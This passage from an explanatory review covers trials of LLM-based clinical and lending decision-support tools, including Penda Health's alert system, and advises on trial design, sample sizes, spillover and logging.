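In the first month, officers with the tool left only slightly fewer visits in red than those without it. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found most of them sound, and began encouraging officers to act on them. Colleagues in each clinic promoted the tool and coached others. Penda also told each officer how often she left visits in red and how that compared with her peers.

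The gap opened after this campaign began, but Penda had also fixed a delay that often made early alerts arrive too late to be useful. The repaired version responded in under three seconds on average. The later results therefore reflect the alerts, the faster software and the coaching together. A third group with the faster alerts but no coaching would have shown how much the coaching contributed.

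The coaching also turned the behavioural measure into a target. An officer can clear a red alert by changing the treatment, but sometimes also by typing a missing sentence. Among the officers who left the fewest visits in red, the rate fell from about 20% to zero. Independent physicians later found a meaningful treatment error in 68% of visits whose treatment was left in red, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. The colours therefore carry information about treatment, but the physicians accepted the treatment in nearly a third of the visits where it was left in red, so a rate of zero isn't necessarily good. For tests, the colours didn't predict the physicians' judgements, since error rates were about 30% whatever the colour.

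### Fewer errors on paper

The left-in-red rate depends on the model's own opinion of the visit, so Korom and colleagues also needed an outside standard. They asked 108 physicians to rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The table gives results from March onwards. The paper reports relative reductions and the number of errors avoided, from which we calculated the approximate error rates:

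| Type of error | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

In February, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and both could be due to chance. The later result for tests is no longer clear after adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, but the other three results remain clear. Visits with the tool also took longer (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

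The main weakness is that the physicians saw only the notes, which the tool had helped to improve. The largest reduction was in history errors, which include leaving important details out of the record. An officer who already asked about fever but didn't write down the answer could improve her rating just by recording it. Better note-taking explains less of the fall in treatment errors, because the notes list the drugs prescribed, but whether a drug looks appropriate still depends on the symptoms the officer recorded.

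Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. By the models' ratings, treatment errors fell by 19% and 22%, compared with 13% by the physicians' ratings. The paper suggests a possible reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. After weeks of writing notes to pass one language model's checks, officers may have learned to write notes that another would rate highly.

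The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one, so it worries us less than a shared preference for fuller notes.

OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. They published their analysis code but not the patient data, so outsiders can check the method but can't rerun the analysis.

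### Asking a doctor who met the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes mean better decisions. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, then revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patients, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study covers 660 visits, but the ratings come from the last 491 because a software error had kept the two plans in the same order until then.

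The advice changed the plans. Workers revised the diagnosis in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read some of the notes afterwards preferred the revised versions, as the results from Korom and colleagues' panel would suggest. But the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

Laboratory results also didn't clearly show better decisions. After receiving the advice, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They didn't detect significantly more of these conditions.

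Someone who reads only the notes can't detect what the worker never asked or never wrote down. If a worker misses a child's laboured breathing and records a simple cold, the model may suggest sensible treatment for a cold. The revised note looks better to that reader, but a physician who has seen the child knows the plan is wrong.

This shows that the rating method matters, since two groups of physicians reached different conclusions about the same kind of change. It doesn't refute the Penda results, because the health workers had less training than Penda's officers, received no coaching to act on the advice, and made plans that didn't affect anyone's treatment.

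### When is a paragraph of advice an override?

The model in Kano made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third of them. If a worker accepts a new test but rejects a new drug, it's unclear whether she has overridden the advice. In a later trial at Penda, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged that officers had followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The override rate is therefore 23% if partial acceptance counts as following the advice, and about 80% if it doesn't.

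Counting recorded decisions, such as which drugs and tests the clinician ordered, avoids this choice but can't show whether the changes were good. In Kano, the model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this is a discrimination problem, and following more of the recommendations would not solve it.

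The left-in-red rate has the same blind spot, because it counts acceptance of bad advice as success. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics in 2024, found harmful advice in 115 visits. In 67 of them, the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes, although clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. Some may have intended the same treatment anyway. (The trial with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice measured this kind of harm more directly.)

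Free-text advice also depends on what the clinician writes. In Dane County, the judge's opinion of a defendant did not affect the printout, but at Penda, an officer who writes that a child "vomits everything" may get different advice from a colleague who writes "vomiting" about the same child. The alerts also change how officers write, and the new notes then produce different alerts. Fuller notes might leave fewer omissions for the model to flag or include more details that it flags, so the difference in the left-in-red rate between the two groups could overstate or understate the change in care.

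Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, to test how much of the problem came from the notes. The model's feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

### What happened to patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. In Korom and colleagues' study, 3.8% of those treated by officers with the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. By our rough calculation, a study would need about 24,000 answers per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference this small. This one had fewer than 8,000 per group, because over 60% of patients gave no answer.

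Patients' answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients whose officers had prescribed inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a general trade-off between outcomes that researchers can more easily attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more, such as deaths, but have many other causes.

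Agweyu and colleagues' trial, which ran from April to July 2025, used a stronger outcome. It randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to hospital or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

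The result can change direction after adjustment because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the control group. If its patients were more likely to have treatment failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is probably fairer, but a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of benefit. The trial was also designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

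In the trial, as in the earlier study, reviewers who read the notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. The trial found no clear change in the correct use of antibiotics, although spending on them fell by about $0.15 per patient. Several authors worked for Penda, and none worked for OpenAI.

Two other live trials, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested chatbots, so their results would not establish whether alerts about a clinician's own notes help patients.

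Agweyu and colleagues' trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It added no incentives to use the tool, while the earlier study relied on coaching. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some control officers had probably just spent weeks learning to avoid red alerts. If they kept those habits, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller than the difference between officers who had used the tool and officers who never had. The model was switched off in the control group, and the paper reports no hidden alerts. If the model had kept running unseen, its first responses could have shown whether those officers were still avoiding the mistakes it had flagged.

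## Planning a new test: sample size, spillover and change over time

The second Penda trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, and some officers in its control group had probably already learned from the tool. Both problems are hard to fix once a trial has begun.

### What to vary and what to record

What a trial should vary depends on its question:

| Question | What to vary | Earlier example |
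|---|---|---|
| Does the tool as a whole change decisions? | Whether people see its output | Dane County bail |
| Does explicit advice change them? | Whether a recommendation comes with the same prediction | Kentucky bail |
| Do people notice wrong advice? | Whether the advice is correct | Mammograms with planted errors |
| Do overrides help? | How easily people can override | The trade-credit slider |
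| Do people use what the model doesn't know? | Whether they see that information | X-rays with and without the history |

A trial can vary two of these at once, as the X-ray experiment did. But measuring whether one changes the effect of the other takes about four times as many cases as measuring a same-sized effect of either one alone.

Before the decision, the software should save the facts of the case and the recommendation. Asking staff for a first answer before they see the recommendation is useful mainly if they will also have to give one at work. After the decision, the software should save the final decision, any smaller related decisions (such as the amount of bail), and whether the person opened the output.

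The outcome is harder to choose, because researchers need one they can observe for everyone, whatever the decision. They should also fix it in advance, so that they can't pick whichever measure happened to improve. Two registered trials with loan officers did this in different ways.

In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, Su (2025) plans to give half of 200 loan officers an AI assistant. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans. Suppose officers without the assistant approve 60 of 100 applications and 6 borrowers default (10%), while officers with it approve 50 and 4 default (8%). The default rate is lower, but perhaps only because the officers with the assistant were stricter. Profit per application could be calculated for every application, with rejected ones counted as zero. It would show whether the bank gained, but not whether officers had become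 better at judging which borrowers would repay. The public entry doesn't define "performance", which could mean defaults, late payments or profit.

Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, chose an outcome that covers every case: whether each decision to approve or deny a loan was correct. In their earlier experiment, described in *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), they gave 150 loan specialists simplified versions of real applications. They knew who had repaid, so they could score a decision even when a participant denied the loan. This method is less realistic than actual lending, since participants risked only a ten-cent bonus per correct decision.

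The specialists did best when they saw only whether the AI's score was above or below 50%. Their accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than with the exact score and 6 points higher than with no score. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a separate cut-off for each person would add another 2.5 points on average, and the registered trial tests personal cut-offs.

No results from either trial seem to have appeared by early October 2026. Hoong and Dreyfuss planned to finish in June 2025. Under Su's plan, officers have the assistant until 30 September 2026, and the trial ends a year later.

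### How many cases

For a comparison of two percentages, the usual formula is:

*cases per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. To detect a rise in agreement from 70% to 75.6%, about the size of the effect in Dane County, a trial needs 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.184) ÷ 0.056², or about 990 cases per arm.

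Detecting an effect on outcomes takes far more cases. Suppose 25% of cases end badly, the advice changes 5.6% of decisions, and each changed decision lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points. The overall rate then falls by 5.6% of 20 points, or about 1.1 points, and the trial needs roughly 23,000 cases per arm. This difference is a fifth as large as the change in decisions, so the sample has to be nearly 25 times as big. With 990 cases per arm, a trial could reliably detect an improvement in outcomes only if more than nine in ten of the changed decisions prevented a bad outcome.

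This calculation assumes that nobody defies the advice, so that a 5.6-point rise in agreement means 5.6% of decisions changed. Agreement would rise by the same amount if 10.6% of decisions moved towards the advice and 5% moved away. If all those changes helped equally, the outcome would improve by 3.1 points and about 2,900 cases per arm would be enough. If the moves away did as much harm as the moves towards the advice did good, the improvement would be 1.1 points, as in the original calculation. Planners who don't know which to expect should base the sample size on the smaller effect.

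Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, use the same assumption to work backwards from a finished trial:

*average benefit per changed decision = effect on outcomes ÷ effect on agreement*

In the example, 1.12 ÷ 5.6 = 0.2, which is the original 20 points. The formula also requires that the advice affect outcomes only by changing the decision, which was doubtful in Dane County because the printout also influenced supervision.

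### Randomising by case, person or site

Randomising by case, as Dane County did, needs the fewest cases. But each person then works both with and without the advice, and may learn to guess it when it is hidden. Hanson said he did. If a judge's guesses raise her agreement with the hidden advice from 70% to 72.8%, the gap between cases with and without visible advice halves from 5.6 to 2.8 points. Detecting a gap of that size would take more than 3,800 cases per arm.

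Seeing advice only some of the time can also change how people respond when they do see it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who becomes more responsive as she sees recommendations in a larger share of her cases. Suppose two identical judges would each disagree with 30 of every 100 recommendations if they never saw them. With the advice in half her cases, a judge gives way on 40% of those disagreements, and with the advice in every case she gives way on 60%:

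| Design | Rise in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both judges see the advice in a random half of their cases | 30 × 40% = 12 points |
| One judge always sees it, the other never does | 30 × 60% = 18 points |

A court that plans to show the advice in every case should expect an 18-point effect, so randomising by case underestimates it. Randomising by case can instead overestimate the effect if a judge can act on only a limited number of "high risk" warnings, because she will respond less to each one when she sees them all than in a trial that shows her half of them.

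Imai and colleagues tested for spillover in Dane County and found no clear evidence of it. But Raji and Liu argue that the test couldn't detect the kind they describe. The test checked whether the order of cases with and without the printout mattered, and the judge saw the printout in about half his cases whatever the order. Raji and Liu's results come from models and simulations, so they show that spillover could be a serious problem but don't establish that it was one in Dane County.

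Randomising by person keeps the two conditions apart, but decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so each extra case adds less information:

*effective cases = actual cases ÷ [1 + (cases per person − 1) × correlation]*

The correlation is 0 if one officer's decisions are no more alike than decisions by different officers, and 1 if they are all the same. Su plans for 5,000 applications, or about 25 per officer. With a correlation of 0.05, they are worth 5,000 ÷ 2.2, or about 2,270 independent applications. With a correlation of 0.10, they are worth about 1,470. (The registry entry says the treatment isn't clustered. That is true of the officers, but not of the applications each one handles.)

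A trial that is too small usually needs more officers, because adding more cases per officer doesn't help much. With a correlation of 0.05 between cases decided by the same officer, 25 cases from one officer give about as much information as 11 independent cases, and 100 give about as much as 17. The limit is 20, however many cases the officer decides.

People also influence their colleagues. Wang and Baiocchi point out that clinicians may change each other's opinion of a tool, and that patients compete for scarce resources. If alerts send more patients to intensive care, patients whose doctors have no alerts may find the beds full, which would make the alerts look better than they are. Randomising whole hospitals or branches avoids this at a high price. The table shows what each design needs to detect the same 5.6-point rise, with invented but plausible correlations:

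| Randomise by | Cases in each group | Correlation | Cases per arm | People or sites per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | – | – | 990 | – |
| Officer | 25 | 0.05 | 2,200 | 88 |
| Branch | 500 | 0.02 | 11,000 | 22 |

An agency with few staff may do better to randomise by case and accept some bias. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who gradually come to rely on a tool, and compared randomising by case with a design that schedules when each person has the tool. The by-case estimates were biased but varied less. When reliance grew moderately, they were closer to the truth on average unless the trial had more than about 830 decision-makers. When reliance grew strongly, that threshold fell to about 175. The median trial among the 274 they reviewed had 89 decision-makers.

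### How the effect changes with use

A month-long trial measures how people respond to a tool while it is new to them. In the western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score's effect on low-risk reports faded. In the hospitals Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, radiologists rejected fewer and fewer of the AI's findings. Some people used the tool more than once in all 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, but only 51 of the trials examined such changes.

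Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, some never, and having others start or stop at staggered times. These invented results for month six show what each group adds:

| Caseworkers in month six | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 70% |
| Have it for the first time | 76% |
| Have had it since month one | 73% |
| Had it for five months and have just lost it | 66% |

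The tool helps newcomers by 6 points, but half of that benefit disappears with use (76% to 73%). A trial with only the "always" and "never" groups would show a 3-point gain that looks steady. It would also not show the deskilling among caseworkers who lose the tool, who do 4 points worse than those who never had it.

The benefit may have shrunk because caseworkers started to accept wrong advice or to ignore good advice. These problems have different remedies, and the percentages don't show which one occurred. An agency can find out by checking whether agreement rose on the wrong recommendations or fell on the right ones. The full design needs at least two people per period, or 12 for six monthly periods, and far more for a precise answer. A small agency could use just the four groups in the table.

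Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence on deskilling as nascent. They cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors performing colonoscopies at several centres after exposure to AI. That study was observational, so something other than the AI could have changed the doctors' performance. Withdrawing the tool from randomly chosen people would be a better test.

The model may change too. If a lender retrains it during the trial on decisions from both groups, officers' decisions in one group affect the advice given in the other. The clearest examples come from consumer apps. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment in which users in the control group also began to consume newer content, because their algorithm was learning from the treated users' data. This makes the groups more alike, so the effect looks smaller. The size of the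 problem depends on how much the intervention changes. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the intervention altered only about 0.25% of the content that treated users saw each day, which left little room for spillover.

One remedy, proposed in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), is to update each group's model only with that group's data. A bank with 5,000 applications may have too little data to split, and would do better to freeze the model until the trial ends. The trial would then not measure the effects of later retraining. Retraining carries its own risk because a lender sees repayment only on loans it makes, so the more closely officers follow the model, the less it can learn about the applicants it wrongly rejects.

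### Logging advice and reasons

The software should log its recommendation in every case, whether or not the decision-maker sees it, as Penda did by running its model silently in the control group. Otherwise, nobody can calculate how often people agree with the recommendation without seeing it. Recalculating recommendations later is risky because the software and the records can change, as the records did in Allegheny County. According to Su's entry, officers with access will upload applications for the assistant to assess, but the entry doesn't mention assessing the control officers' applications. Unless the bank does that too, it can't compare agreement between the groups.

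Many agencies ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the tool, so overriding takes more work than accepting. If an officer mildly disagrees with ten recommendations a day and each reason takes five minutes to write, accepting all ten saves her 50 minutes. Officers in the control group have no recommendations to override, so they never have to write a reason, and the trial measures the combined effect of the advice and the paperwork.

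Small changes in what an employer asks for may affect decisions. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by its researcher Tian Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The experiment didn't test requiring officers to give reasons for overriding the AI, but if encouraging disagreement can change decisions, a form that discourages it probably can too.

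A fairer rule is to ask officers for a one-sentence reason for every decision in both groups. If that takes too long, the software can pick one decision in ten at random and ask for a reason after the officer has committed to it, so that an override takes no more work than an acceptance. Reasons for acceptances also help explain the overrides. If officers mention a supportive family in 8% of their overrides and just as often when they agree with the tool, it probably isn't the private information behind the overrides.
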